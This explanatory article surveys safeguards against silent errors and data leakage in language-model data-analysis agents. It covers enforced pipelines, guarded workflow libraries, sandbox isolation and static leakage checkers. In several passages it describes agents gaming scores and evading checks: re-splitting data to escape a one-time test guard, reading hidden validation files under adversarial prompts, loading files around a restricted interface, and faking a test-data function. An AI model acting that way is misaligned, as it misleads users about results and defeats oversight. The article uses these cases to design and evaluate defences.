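# Enforced workflows, statistical guardrails and reviewer agents for automated data analysis

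## Which errors are these safeguards meant to stop?

A data-analysis agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and reports the result. The user uploads a spreadsheet or connects a database, asks a question in ordinary English, and gets back a number, a chart or a predictive model, often without seeing the code. Some mistakes, such as a misspelt column name, stop the program with an error message, and the agent tries again. Others, called silent errors, let the code run and produce a plausible but wrong result with no sign of failure. Researchers have proposed safeguards against silent errors, including software that enforces a set order of steps, statistical rules that limit false findings, reviewer agents (separate language-model agents that judge an analysis they did not produce), reporting checklists and human approval.

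*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes an analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Some invented figures show what can go wrong. The North has 100 paying customers who brought in $50,000, plus 100 trial accounts that brought in nothing. The South has 200 paying customers who brought in $80,000, and no trial accounts. The right answer is the North, at $500 per customer against $400. If the query doesn't filter out trial accounts, the North's average drops to $250 and the agent reports the South. If the query totals revenue without dividing by the number of customers, the agent also reports the South. Both queries run, and the agent may still say that it excluded trial accounts. Because both mistakes lead to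 the same wrong answer, a second attempt with a different mistake would seem to confirm the first.

Running the agent again may reproduce the first mistake. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which studied software repairs rather than data analysis, compared a model's wrong patches for the same task across five runs and found them nearly identical. Using a different model helps somewhat. GPT-5 and Llama 4, which have since been superseded, both got about half of the tasks silently wrong where at least one of them did.

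The trial-accounts case belongs to a broad class of errors, choosing the wrong data or joining it wrongly. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) adds the use of a wrong denominator and of a data dictionary that gives an outdated meaning for a column. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, and *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lost a whole year of data that way without any error message. Yan, Deng and colleagues also audited 580 zero-scored runs of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own work, and found silent errors in 405 of them. In all these mistakes the code itself is valid, so someone has to know what the question meant.

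### Leakage

Many analyses end in a predictive model, such as one that identifies customers who are about to cancel. The analyst fits the model on some rows, sets the rest aside as held-out data (the test set), and uses the model's accuracy on those held-out rows to estimate its accuracy on new cases. Data leakage occurs when the analyst builds the model with information that should be unavailable until someone evaluates or uses the model. Leakage usually makes the accuracy estimate too high. Human analysts often make this mistake. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

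Preprocessing leakage occurs when an analyst fits a preparatory step on all the data before splitting it into training and held-out rows. Scaling, for example, subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the analyst computes those two numbers from the whole table, they depend partly on the held-out rows. The remedy is to split first and compute both numbers from the training rows alone.

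Overlap means that the same rows, or near-copies of them, are in both the training and the held-out data. It can happen when an agent passes the full table to the fitting function or when the raw data contain duplicates. Adding artificial cases of a rare outcome, as analysts often do, can also cause it. A popular method called SMOTE makes each artificial case by interpolating between a real case and a close neighbour. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) explains that doing this before the split puts close neighbours in both sets, so the model scores well by memorizing training cases.

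Repeated use of the test set can leak information even when nobody looks at the held-out rows. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a reference page for a data-checking library, explains that each time a team picks its next model by the score on the same held-out data, a little information about that data passes into the choice. An agent can try twenty model variants in minutes. If all twenty guess at random between two equally common classes, the best of them will get about 59% right on average when scored on the same 100 held-out cases.

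Time leakage and group leakage can occur even when the training and test sets share no rows. Time leakage occurs when a forecasting model learns from records later than those used to test it. Group leakage occurs when, for example, rows from one patient appear in both sets, so the model can do well by recognising the patient. DataEval also lists columns that would not be available when the model is in use. In its example, a model learns to read targeting marks burned into military images, but those marks appear mostly after an operator has already found the target. Whether a column is legitimate depends on domain knowledge that the table alone does not contain.

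### A 3% error rate from pure noise

A well-known textbook simulation shows how bad preprocessing leakage can get. Take 50 cases, 25 in each of two classes, and 5,000 predictors that are random numbers with no relation to the class. The true error of any classifier is 50%. Now follow a common recipe:

1. Pick the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 cases.
2. Using only those, give each case the class of the most similar case in the training data (the nearest-neighbour rule).
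3. Estimate the error by cross-validation: cut the cases into several parts, called folds, hold out one fold at a time, classify it using the others, and average the errors.

Over 50 repetitions of the simulation, the estimated error averaged 3%.

The selection in step 1 causes the error. With 50 cases, the correlation between a random predictor and the class scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 5,000 predictors, around 100 will exceed 0.29 by luck, and the recipe keeps those. Because the selection used all 50 cases, the chosen predictors look good even on the cases that step 3 later "holds out". In the textbook's example, their correlations with the class still averaged about 0.28 when checked on just ten randomly drawn cases.

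Repeating the selection for each fold removes the bias. The analyst sets the fold aside, chooses the 100 predictors from the remaining cases, fits the classifier on those cases, and only then classifies the fold. Let D be the training cases, and let x and y be the predictors and class of a held-out case. The whole rule f, including the selection, now depends only on D. Since y is independent of both D and x, and each class is equally likely, f(x) differs from y with probability one half, whatever f is. Under the faulty recipe, f also depends on y through the list of 100 predictors, so the argument fails. With the selection repeated for each fold, the correlations in the held-out cases averaged about zero.

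The same thing happened with real data. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* recounts how Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined a published analysis of gene-expression data with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 predictors. The original analysis had selected genes outside the resampling, and its leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one case at a time, had given error rates very close to zero.

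Leakage inflates scores less when a dataset has few columns and a real signal. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this inflation on 2,047 benchmark datasets, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Cherry-picking the random seed added 0.045, what the paper calls peeking added 0.040, and duplicates in 10% of rows added 0.013 to 0.026 for high-capacity models. The paper concludes that courses stress keeping steps such as scaling inside each fold more than the risk justifies. That conclusion holds for tables whose rows are independent. When rows have a time order or belong to groups, the "clean" random split already leaks, so the paper treats its figures as lower bounds.

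### Errors in testing hypotheses

Other analyses test whether an effect exists, such as whether a new drug changed blood pressure. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

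An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 accepts a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true, which is called a type I error, or false positive. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect that exists. It grows with the size of the effect and the number of cases, and shrinks as the threshold gets stricter. A study comparing two groups needs about 64 people in each to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold.

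A test is unsuitable when the data do not meet its assumptions, so its false-positive rate is no longer 5%. The ordinary t-test, which compares two averages, assumes independent rows. Suppose ten patients, five on each of two treatments, each give twenty readings, and half of the variation in the readings comes from differences between patients. A t-test that treats these as 200 independent readings will find a "significant" difference between two identical treatments more than half the time, and its output will look like that of any other t-test.

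Uncorrected multiple testing also raises the chance of a false positive above 5%, even if each test is sound. Twenty independent tests of true null hypotheses give at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.0025. This reduces false positives, but in the study with 64 people per group it also cuts the power from 80% to about 40%, so the study would miss more than half of the real effects of that size.

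### What a safeguard does, and what it has to know

A safeguard can advise against an error, detect it, block it, or make it impossible. These approaches need quite different amounts of information about the analysis.

Advice goes into the agent's instructions or a checklist. For example, one prompt in Dutta and Moharir's experiment asks the model to summarise the intended operations before it writes the query. Because advice needs no access to the code or the data, it is easy to add and usable in many kinds of analysis, but the agent can ignore it.

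Detection tools check existing code. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) searches notebooks for data preparation that comes before the call that splits the data. To do this, it must identify which functions learn from the data and which variables contain test rows. It does not take the purpose of the analysis into account, so it cannot catch the missing filter on trial accounts. A reviewer agent might catch that error if it has the question and the meaning of the columns as well as the code.

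A guard is software that refuses an operation when a stated rule is broken, and a gate is a check that work must pass between two stages. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* proposes guards that reject leakage when a function is called. The software must track the state of the data, such as whether a table has been split, and someone must have written the rule beforehand. The paper claims a guarantee only for the cases its grammar covers.

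Making an error impossible usually means withholding data from the agent. Someone must choose which rows to withhold before the work starts. Choosing well requires knowing about the patients and dates in the data, but not understanding the agent's code. In *ML2B* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write machine-learning pipelines, one submission format passes only the training data to the training function. Some agents ignored this interface and loaded the data files directly from inside the function, so restricting a function's arguments does not withhold data if the files are still on the disk.

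### Score, silent errors and false alarms

Experiments on safeguards measure three quantities that are easy to confuse. The benchmark score is, in the simplest case, the share of tasks answered correctly. The silent error rate is the share of tasks given a wrong answer that looks normal. The false alarm rate is the share of sound analyses that the safeguard flags or blocks.

An agent's score can rise without its silent errors falling, because tasks can also end in open failure, where the agent gives up or delivers nothing. Suppose an agent gives 50 correct answers in 100 tasks, makes 30 silent errors and fails openly on 20. A change that makes it always answer might produce 60 correct answers and 40 silent errors. The score would rise by ten, but so would the number of wrong results that someone may act on. A guard that turned 15 of the original 30 silent errors into refusals would leave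 the score at 50 but be far more useful to most users.

A correct answer can also rest on a faulty computation. Dutta and Moharir gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 100 database questions and checked both the answers and the queries behind them. When they simply asked for a query, 84 queries ran without an error, but only 20 of those returned the reference answer. When they asked the model to summarize the operations before writing the query, 22 answers were correct. However, the number of correct answers that came from invalid queries rose from 11 to 13, so the number that were both correct and validly computed stayed at nine. Differences of two in 100 may well be chance, and a check against a reference query can reject a legitimate alternative query. Still, the experiment shows that the number of correct answers can change without a change in the number that are validly computed.

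Evaluations should report false alarms both as a share of all alarms and as a share of sound submissions. In *ML2B*, a static checker, which reads code without running it, flagged fewer than 10% of 2,520 submissions for leakage. It flagged 81 because of a training function that had no prediction data to leak, and 33 because of a trivial one-argument function. If those groups do not overlap, there were 114 false alarms and roughly 100 submissions, about 4%, with possible real leakage. About half of the alarms would then be false, and about one in twenty sound submissions would be flagged. Many evaluations give neither rate. Yan and colleagues report scores, silent errors and undelivered answers separately, but not how often their system rejects sound steps.

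## Can software force the split to come first?

To prevent preprocessing leakage, software can split the data before preparing it, or refuse to run the steps in any other order. Tools that do this differ mainly in how easily an analyst or agent can bypass them.

### The scikit-learn Pipeline

Scikit-learn, the most widely used Python library for predictive models, separates learning a transformation from applying it. A scaler's "fit" method computes the numbers it needs, and its "transform" method uses them to rescale whatever rows it receives. A Pipeline joins several such steps to a model. When the analyst fits the Pipeline, it fits each step in turn, passes the transformed rows to the next, and finally trains the model. When the analyst asks for predictions, the Pipeline applies the fitted steps without refitting them. In cross-validation, scikit-learn fits a fresh copy of the whole Pipeline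 for each fold, using only the other folds, and scores it on the held-out fold. The scaler therefore never learns from the rows used to score the model, and the analyst doesn't have to remember to keep them separate.

*Common pitfalls*, a chapter of the scikit-learn user guide, has a version of the pure-noise simulation with 200 cases and 10,000 random predictors. Choosing the 25 best predictors before the split gives an accuracy of 0.76, while choosing them inside a Pipeline gives 0.5, no better than guessing. A Pipeline also prevents the mistake of scaling the training rows but not the test rows. In the guide's example, that mistake raises the mean squared error from 0.90 to 62.80, again without an error message.

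None of this helps an analyst who works outside the Pipeline. If an agent picks the 25 predictors first and then feeds the reduced table to a Pipeline, the Pipeline treats each fold correctly, but the test rows have already influenced the choice of columns. An ordinary table carries no record of that. A Pipeline also doesn't limit how often anyone scores models on the test rows.

Published research suggests that good advice and optional tools leave many errors in place. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers, and in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* they suggest that this is a vast underestimate.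 The list covers only papers that somebody checked, so it gives no rate for science as a whole, but some of the individual reviews found high rates. In clinical epidemiology, 48 of 71 papers had chosen their predictors using training and test rows together. The oldest review dates from 2001, before scikit-learn existed, so the list can't show how well a Pipeline works for the people who use one.

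### Refusing the call

Simon Roth's *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (March 2026) builds the rule into the functions. A grammar here is a small set of operations with rules about which may follow which. Roth's has eight operations, available as a Python and an R library. They are typed, meaning that each accepts only certain kinds of object and returns one kind. For example, "fit" returns a model, and "evaluate" can score only a model.

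| Operation | What it does | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| split | Divides a table into training, validation and test rows | Nothing |
| cv | Makes cross-validation folds | Test rows, and data that never went through split |
| prepare | Fits scaling, encoding and the filling of gaps | Test rows, and data that never went through split |
| fit | Trains a model, preparing the data within each fold | Test rows, and data that never went through split |
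| predict | Applies a model to any rows | An untrained model |
| explain | Reports which predictors matter to a model | An untrained model |
| evaluate | Scores a model during development, any number of times | Test rows, data that never went through split, and an untrained model |
| assess | Scores a model on the test rows | Other rows, test rows that someone has already assessed, and an untrained model |

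These refusals enforce four hard constraints. An analyst may assess a given set of test rows only once. Preparation must follow the split and happen separately in each fold. Each operation accepts only the correct type of object, so an analyst can't train on test rows or score a model that doesn't exist yet. "Fit" accepts only data that "split" has registered.

The library needs some way to recognise the data. When "split" runs, it computes a fingerprint of each part, a short code derived from the contents, and stores it in a registry with the label "train", "valid" or "test". Later calls look the fingerprint up. A typical analysis then runs as follows:

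1. The agent splits the table.
2. It trains a model on the training rows, evaluates it on the validation rows, changes something and tries again, as often as it likes.
3. It retrains the best version on the training and validation rows together.
4. It assesses that model on the test rows, and the registry marks those rows as used.

Other libraries offer these pieces but don't enforce the separation between steps 2 and 4. The R framework tidymodels, for example, has a function intended for one final test, but an analyst can keep scoring models on the test set without raising an error. In Roth's library, a second call to "assess" on the same rows raises an error at runtime, before computing a score, because the holdout has already been assessed. This happens even if the model is different.

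For an agent, this turns a silent error into an ordinary error message. But agents respond to error messages by trying something else, and one of the workflows that Roth lists as escaping the guard is easy to try. The agent calls "split" again with a different random seed. The new test rows have a new fingerprint, so "assess" runs, and an agent could repeat this until some split gave a flattering score. The other main escape is to add a column computed from the outcome before calling "split", since the library accepts the resulting table like any other. Restarting the session also clears the registry, and one setting switches all the guards off. Roth therefore claims a guarantee only for an analysis that uses the eight operations alone, in one session, with one split and no hand-made columns before it.

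Even then, the validation rows become less reliable with repeated use. An agent that tries 500 settings will end up with a validation score that is too high, and the library counts such calls but doesn't refuse them. The final test score stays unbiased, which is the purpose of the design. Holding out two sets of rows also leaves less data for training. Below about 30 rows, Roth considers a separate test set pointless and recommends testing on one case at a time instead. The guards would also block some sound methods that use test rows without their outcomes.

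Whether the library reduces errors in practice is still unknown. Roth left that to a later experiment in which students would write code with either this library or scikit-learn, and an automated checker, blinded to group, would look for leakage. Twenty-five students per group would be enough to detect a large effect. If both groups leaked equally often, Roth writes, the library would be correct but "practically inert". No results from such a study seem to have appeared. Roth also predicts that the guards will work as well on code from language models as on code from people, but nobody appears to have tested that either. Because Roth develops and distributes the software, an independent test would be stronger evidence.

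### Which leaks are worth blocking?

Roth's companion study, *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much each leak changed AUC by running the same workflow on the same data and folds, once clean and once with a single leak. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 predictors.

| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling, encoding or binning fitted on all rows | under 0.005 |
| Predictors chosen using all rows, ordinary tables | 0.001 |
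| Predictors chosen using all rows, more than one predictor per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Categories replaced by their average outcome, computed on all rows | 0.021 |
| Training stopped by looking at the test score | 0.008 |
| Algorithm chosen by its test score | 0.013 |
| Best of ten model settings, by test score | 0.040 |
| Best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Duplicates of 10% of rows, flexible models | 0.013 to 0.026 |
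| Random split of data with a real time order (14 datasets) | 0.023 |
| Random split of grouped data (one dataset) | 0.01 |

The preparatory steps most worth putting inside a Pipeline are those that use the outcome, because they leak. Steps that ignore the outcome, such as scaling, barely do. Choosing predictors is harmless in a table with 18 columns, but in tables with about as many predictors as rows, as in gene data, it raised the AUC by up to 0.10. Roth's experiments on this kind of leakage don't include imputation, which can use the outcome column to guess missing values.

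Before seeing the results, Roth recorded three predictions derived from the grammar. Two came true. Choosing an algorithm by its test score inflated that score, and reporting the best of several random seeds inflated it in 92% of datasets. The third was that outcomes would leak through stacking, in which a second model learns to combine the predictions of several others. Scores instead came out slightly lower, because each first-stage model had made its predictions for rows it hadn't trained on.

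The two confirmations are weaker than they look. Choosing an algorithm raised the AUC by 0.013 whether the screen contained eleven algorithms or one. With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so at least part of that gain must come from some other difference between the two workflows. In a second experiment in the same study, the gain from picking the best of ten seeds was 0.016 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. The figure of 0.045 presumably includes some other source of luck, such as which rows land in which fold.

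Part of the rise for model settings reflects settings that really were better, because the leaky workflow picked the best of ten while the clean one picked one at random. Roth used the seed experiment to separate real improvement from luck, assuming that seeds differ only by luck. Luck accounted for 88% of the rise at 2,000 rows, but only 10%, or about 0.004, at 10,000 rows. Allowing only one final test therefore matters most for tables with a few thousand rows or fewer. With ten settings to choose from, it prevents very little of the rise on larger tables of independent rows, but an agent that tries thousands of settings would gain more from luck.

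### Patients, batches and dates

The last two rows of the table concern a split that comes first but divides the data wrongly. The time-order figure is an average of very uneven results. Only 57% of the 14 datasets showed any rise, and the rise for credit-card fraud data was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 in the full set. Group leakage was hard to measure because most public datasets have had their patient or customer ID numbers removed.

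bioLeak, an R package for biomedical data, makes the analyst say how the rows depend on each other. It can keep all samples from one patient in the same fold, keep whole laboratory batches together, or hold out one study at a time. For time-ordered data, it trains only on records earlier than those it tests on, with an optional gap between them. Within each fold it fits imputation, scaling and the choice of predictors on the training rows only. A separate check then confirms that no patient or batch appears on both sides.

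The package's own example shows how much still depends on the analyst. It has 160 samples, four from each of 40 patients. Grouping by patient gives five folds with 28 to 36 test samples each. If the analyst names the row number as the grouping column instead, the package runs in the same patient-grouped mode and returns five folds with 31 to 33 test samples each. The summary looks normal, even though one patient's samples may now be in both the training and test sets. By default the overlap check uses the columns that defined the split, so it would presumably pass too. Only someone who knows that the patients gave repeated samples can tell which split is right, and an agent may have only a column name to judge by.

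Separating the data by both patient and site can leave few samples for training. In another example, the package keeps each patient's samples together and also removes training samples from any site that appears in the test fold. In the first fold, it uses 44 samples for testing and 20 for training, and excludes the other 96. A model trained on 20 samples will usually do worse than one trained on 140, so the score may understate the final model's performance.

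BioLeak is also less strict than Roth's library. If an analyst passes in a preparatory step that has already learned from some data, the package normally only issues a warning. It raises an error and runs the overlap check automatically only in strict mode, which is off by default. An agent that reads only the final score could easily miss the warning.

### Taking the file away

All these tools work inside the program that the agent writes, so the agent can leave them out. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a system that puts the control outside that program. The system is meant for language models that propose and test improvements to a predictive model, and it also keeps an error budget across the hypotheses they test. A fixed program first generates a scaffold with a few empty functions, which the language model then fills in.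 One of these functions receives the exploration data, the rows set aside for building the model, and returns a trained model. The scaffold then loads the validation rows, computes the errors of the new model and the baseline on each row, and runs the statistical test. The language model's code does not determine which rows or which test the scaffold uses.

Each hypothesis gets its own validation rows, fixed in advance. The language model proposes each new hypothesis after receiving the last result, so reusing the same rows would let quirks of those rows influence later hypotheses. The drawback is that with five hypotheses, each gets only a fifth of the validation data.

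Passing a function only the exploration data doesn't stop it from opening other files, as some agents did in *ML2B*. To prevent this, Sargsyan runs the code in a Linux namespace, a restricted environment where the data folder contains only the exploration file. Any program the code starts has the same restriction. Validation runs separately afterwards, on a model that can no longer change. This isolation also stops an agent from getting around Roth's guard by splitting the test rows again, because the agent never has access to them.

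Sargsyan tested the isolation on programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (since superseded), with 50 programs per condition. Under an adversarial prompt, every well-formed program read the validation file when only instructions protected it, and none did under isolation. Under honest prompts, no program tried to read the file.

The adversarial result shows that the barrier holds against code written to get past it, but not how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The honest prompts come closer to measuring that. They produced no attempts to get past the barrier in 100 programs across two datasets, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rate might differ in longer and more open-ended work, where an agent has more reason to look for files. Sargsyan also tested the isolation separately from the main system, which did not yet use it. The main system's case studies relied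 on the scaffold passing the right data to the right function.

The barrier requires less of the software than the other methods do. The software doesn't have to understand the code, and the barrier works with any library the agent uses. But a person or a trusted program has to divide the rows sensibly before the agent starts, and the analysis can still mislead in other ways. Sargsyan points out that the language model could define an artificially weak baseline, so that any change would look like an improvement.

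### What no ordering rule catches

The Princeton University list gives a rough idea of how many errors a split-first rule would miss. Its 648 papers come from 41 reviews, and each review is labelled with the problems it found. Sixteen reviews, covering 287 papers, have only labels for problems the rule would miss: related rows on both sides of the split, duplicates, time leakage, illegitimate predictors and unrepresentative samples. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 287 papers, so the exact share means little. Splitting by group or by time would have prevented some of these errors if someone had specified the right column.

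Duplicate rows get through because a random split will put some copies on each side. Roth's registry misses them because it fingerprints whole parts of the table, not single rows. A table with duplicate rows can therefore meet every stated condition and still leak, so the promise that an analysis within those limits will contain none of the measured kinds of leakage seems too strong. Roth concedes elsewhere that the guards can't detect contamination already in the raw data. The effect of duplicates is greatest in flexible models. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, finds the copy and repeats its outcome. Software can remove exact copies before the split, but someone has to decide whether near-copies, such as two scans of one patient taken a minute apart, count as the same case.

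A predictor that encodes the outcome is even harder to guard against, because the leak can remain when every row is on the correct side of the split. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers on predicting civil war that all reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression. One had used predictors that stood in for the outcome. Another had imputed the training and test data together, which a Pipeline or one of Roth's guards could have prevented. The other two had reused a dataset whose missing values were already filled in. Software would have treated that dataset as raw data and split it too late. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not meaningfully outperform logistic regression. They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone.

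Public data can also reach an agent without passing through a file the analyst controls. Sargsyan ran part of the test on a wine dataset that comes with scikit-learn, so generated code could rebuild the hidden rows with a single command. None of the programs did so, perhaps because reading the file was easier. A language model may also have been trained on a public dataset and many published analyses of it. It could then pick the predictors and settings known to work on those rows. A guard or an empty folder cannot remove what the model has learned, so a trustworthy test needs data that was not public when the model was trained.

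## Can a checker find leakage in code already written?

Roth's guards work only when the agent uses Roth's library. A static checker, which reads code without running it, can inspect any ordinary script after the agent has written it. To find leakage, the checker follows the data from the input file to the test score and looks for steps that mix training rows with test rows.

### Six lines and one leak

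The script below predicts loan approvals and scales all the rows before splitting them. It shortens an example from *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025). The right-hand column follows the method that Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić (2022), all at Microsoft, present in *Statically Detecting Data Leakages in Data Science Code*. They believed their method was the first static analysis for leakage. For each variable, their checker records which source and rows the data came from, whether a step has mixed information across rows (if so, the variable is "tainted"), and whether the script trained or tested a model on it.

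| Line | Code | What the checker records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `data = read_csv("credit.csv")` | `data` holds all rows of credit.csv |
| 2 | `X = MinMaxScaler().fit_transform(data[["Age", "Amount"]])` | Scaling mixes rows, so `X` becomes a new, tainted source |
| 3 | `X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, data["Approved"])` | `X_train` and `X_test` hold different rows of `X`, and both inherit the taint |
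| 4 | `model = LogisticRegression()` | Nothing |
| 5 | `model.fit(X_train, y_train)` | `X_train` is training data |
| 6 | `print(model.score(X_test, y_test))` | `X_test` is test data |

After line 6 the checker raises an alarm, because the training and test data come from the same tainted source. If the script had split the table before scaling it, the training and test data would have had separate sources and the checker would have raised no alarm. The checker never opens credit.csv, but it does need a hand-compiled list of the functions that mix rows.

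The technique, abstract interpretation, runs the program on rough descriptions of the data instead of the data itself. These descriptions are conservative, so the checker may flag leak-free code, but it shouldn't miss a leak of the kind it covers, provided it has a rule for every operation in the script. The 2022 prototype lacked rules for some operations in pandas, the usual Python library for tables.

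Urban and colleagues define the absence of leakage to mean that changing any one input row can alter the training data or the test data, but never both. For example, a dataset has four rows with the values 3, 9, 9 and 9, and the first two are used for training. If all four values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before the split, the training values become 0 and 1, and the test values both become 1. Changing the first row to 9 makes all four rows equal, so they all become 0, and a change to one training row has altered the test data as well. If each half is rescaled separately after the split, changing the first row doesn't affect the test values.

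Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić ran their checker on 2,211 notebooks, which are documents where data scientists write and run code in short blocks called cells. They measured only how long it took, which averaged 41 milliseconds per notebook. The later version by Urban and colleagues found 25 real leaks in 2,111 notebooks, 60% more than its predecessor found. 93% of its alarms were real, which implies about two false alarms.

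### Leaks in 107,603 notebooks

In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) also measured how many leaks a checker misses. Their checker covers overlap, preprocessing leakage and repeated use of the test set, which they call multi-test leakage. It labels each step by how it treats rows. Filling a gap with a fixed value treats every row separately and is harmless. Computing a mean or fitting a scaler combines rows, so the checker reports preprocessing leakage if those rows include test rows and the result reaches the training data. A step such as SMOTE makes new rows out of old ones, and the checker assumes that no later split can separate the new rows from the old.

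Multi-test leakage is harder to define because scripts use the same functions to score validation rows and test rows. Yang and colleagues count rows as test data if the script scores them once, and as validation data if it scores them repeatedly. If a notebook has validation data but no test data for any of its models, the checker reports a leak.

They ran the checker on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These were all the notebooks in repositories created in September 2021 that used a supported machine-learning library. The checker reported at least one leak in 29.6% of them. It reported multi-test leakage in 18.5%, preprocessing leakage in 12.3% and overlap in 6.5%. Even among notebooks described as tutorials, it reported at least one leak in 16.2%.

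To measure accuracy, the team labelled 100 of the notebooks by hand. The checker could process 94 of these and gave three verdicts for each, one per type of leak. Of its 41 alarms, 40 were real, a precision of 97.6%. The 94 notebooks contained 59 leaks, counting each type at most once per notebook, so the checker's recall, the share of leaks it found, was 67.8%. With so few leaks in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. Of the 241 "no leak" verdicts, 19 were wrong, or about 8%. The human labellers also made mistakes and had to correct their first labels for seven of the notebooks.

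Unsupported libraries caused six of the 19 misses. In three others, the notebook saved a model to a file and loaded it again, and the checker could not track the model through that step. Most of the rest involved scoring steps that the checker misread or did not recognise.

Only 5.5% of the same notebooks used scikit-learn's Pipeline, and the checker still reported preprocessing leakage in 18.1% of those. Yang and colleagues looked at a sample and found that people often left part of the preparation outside the Pipeline. The leakage rate across all notebooks was lower, at 12.3%, but many notebooks without a Pipeline train no model at all, so the comparison doesn't show that Pipelines increase leakage.

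The analyst also can't tell from an alarm how much the leak matters. The most common sources of preprocessing leakage were scaling, means and standard deviations, and principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few. None of these uses the outcome, and Roth found that scaling on all rows changed AUC by less than 0.005. When Yang and colleagues repaired some notebooks from their collection, the accuracy often barely changed. They therefore intend the warnings to start a discussion, and don't think every one should block the work. A gate that rejected every flagged script would stop many analyses whose scores were nearly right.

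Estimates of the leakage rate also depend heavily on the sample. Yang and colleagues reported preprocessing leakage in about 56% of 670 notebooks from Kaggle, a prediction-competition website, while Urban and colleagues found 25 leaks in 2,111 Kaggle notebooks. Yang's team picked two competitions that need a lot of data preparation, and entrants often join the supplied training and test tables before preparing them. The two checkers also apply different rules, so neither figure is a reliable rate for Kaggle.

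### Automatic repairs

LeakageDetector turns Yang and colleagues' checker into an add-on for programming editors and offers to repair what it finds. AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector*, presented a version for PyCharm, and *LeakageDetector 2.0* followed later that year for notebooks in Visual Studio Code. Both cover the same three types of leakage. The newer version has a rule-based fix for each:

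- **Overlap.** The tool finds the latest split and replaces the data in the faulty training call with the training rows from that split.
- **Preprocessing leakage.** The tool moves the split above the preparation, fits the preparation on the training rows, and applies it to both parts. In the loan script, line 3 would move above line 2.
- **Multi-test leakage.** The tool adds a call to a function named `load_test_data()` and scores the final model on whatever the function returns.

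The last of these is only a placeholder, since no program can produce new test data that nobody has collected. If the function doesn't exist, the script stops with an error message, which is better than a silent error. But an agent told to clear the error could write a function that returns the old test rows.

The user can also hand the flagged code to a language model through Copilot or Continue, two coding assistants, and then accept or reject its proposed change. This could help when the code doesn't fit the tool's patterns. The rule-based fix for preprocessing leakage is fragile even in the published example, which splits a table that the script hasn't defined yet and assigns the split's four outputs in the wrong order. These errors may be in the paper rather than in the software.

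Neither fix has had a real evaluation. The developers tried version 2.0 on 31 files and asked three student volunteers about it, who liked it. They don't report how many leaks either fix removed, or how often the repaired notebook still ran. For detection, they rely on the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured. AlOmar and colleagues surveyed eight participants, who were mostly very satisfied with the fixes, although one was less so. They describe their fixes as skeletons for the user to complete, so a data-analysis agent working alone would have to complete them itself.

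### A language model as the checker

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find and repair leakage. MLE-STAR is an agent that enters Kaggle competitions. It writes a script, tries changes to one part at a time, and keeps the version with the best validation score. Leakage is especially damaging in such a search because it raises the validation score, so a leaky version tends to score higher than sound ones and become the basis for the next round.

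Before each script runs, the leakage checker works as follows:

1. A prompt gives the language model the whole script. It asks the model to copy out the block that prepares the validation and test rows, to check that only training rows influence the training, and to answer either "Yes Data Leakage" or "No Data Leakage".
2. If the answer is yes, another prompt tells the model that validation and test rows are influencing the training, and asks for a corrected block.
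3. The program replaces the old block with the new one.

In one example, the agent joined the training and test tables and filled in missing values, such as passengers' ages, with the median of the combined data. The corrected code computed the statistics from the training rows and applied them to the test rows. The repair prompt states that there is a leak, so a false alarm in step 1 would lead the model to rewrite sound code.

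The published ablation covers a single competition, spaceship-titanic, in which entrants predict which passengers vanished from a fictional spaceship. The agent ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded. With the leakage checker switched off, one refinement raised validation accuracy from 0.8188 to 0.8677 but lowered test accuracy from 0.8033 to 0.7343. The agent had built predictors from the outcome column, which the test set doesn't contain.

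This shows how badly an undetected leak can mislead a search, but not how well the checker works, because Nam and colleagues report no result for the same refinement with the checker on. The checker is also prompted to look for the wrong rows influencing training, whereas this leak came from the wrong column. A language model might well detect it anyway, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

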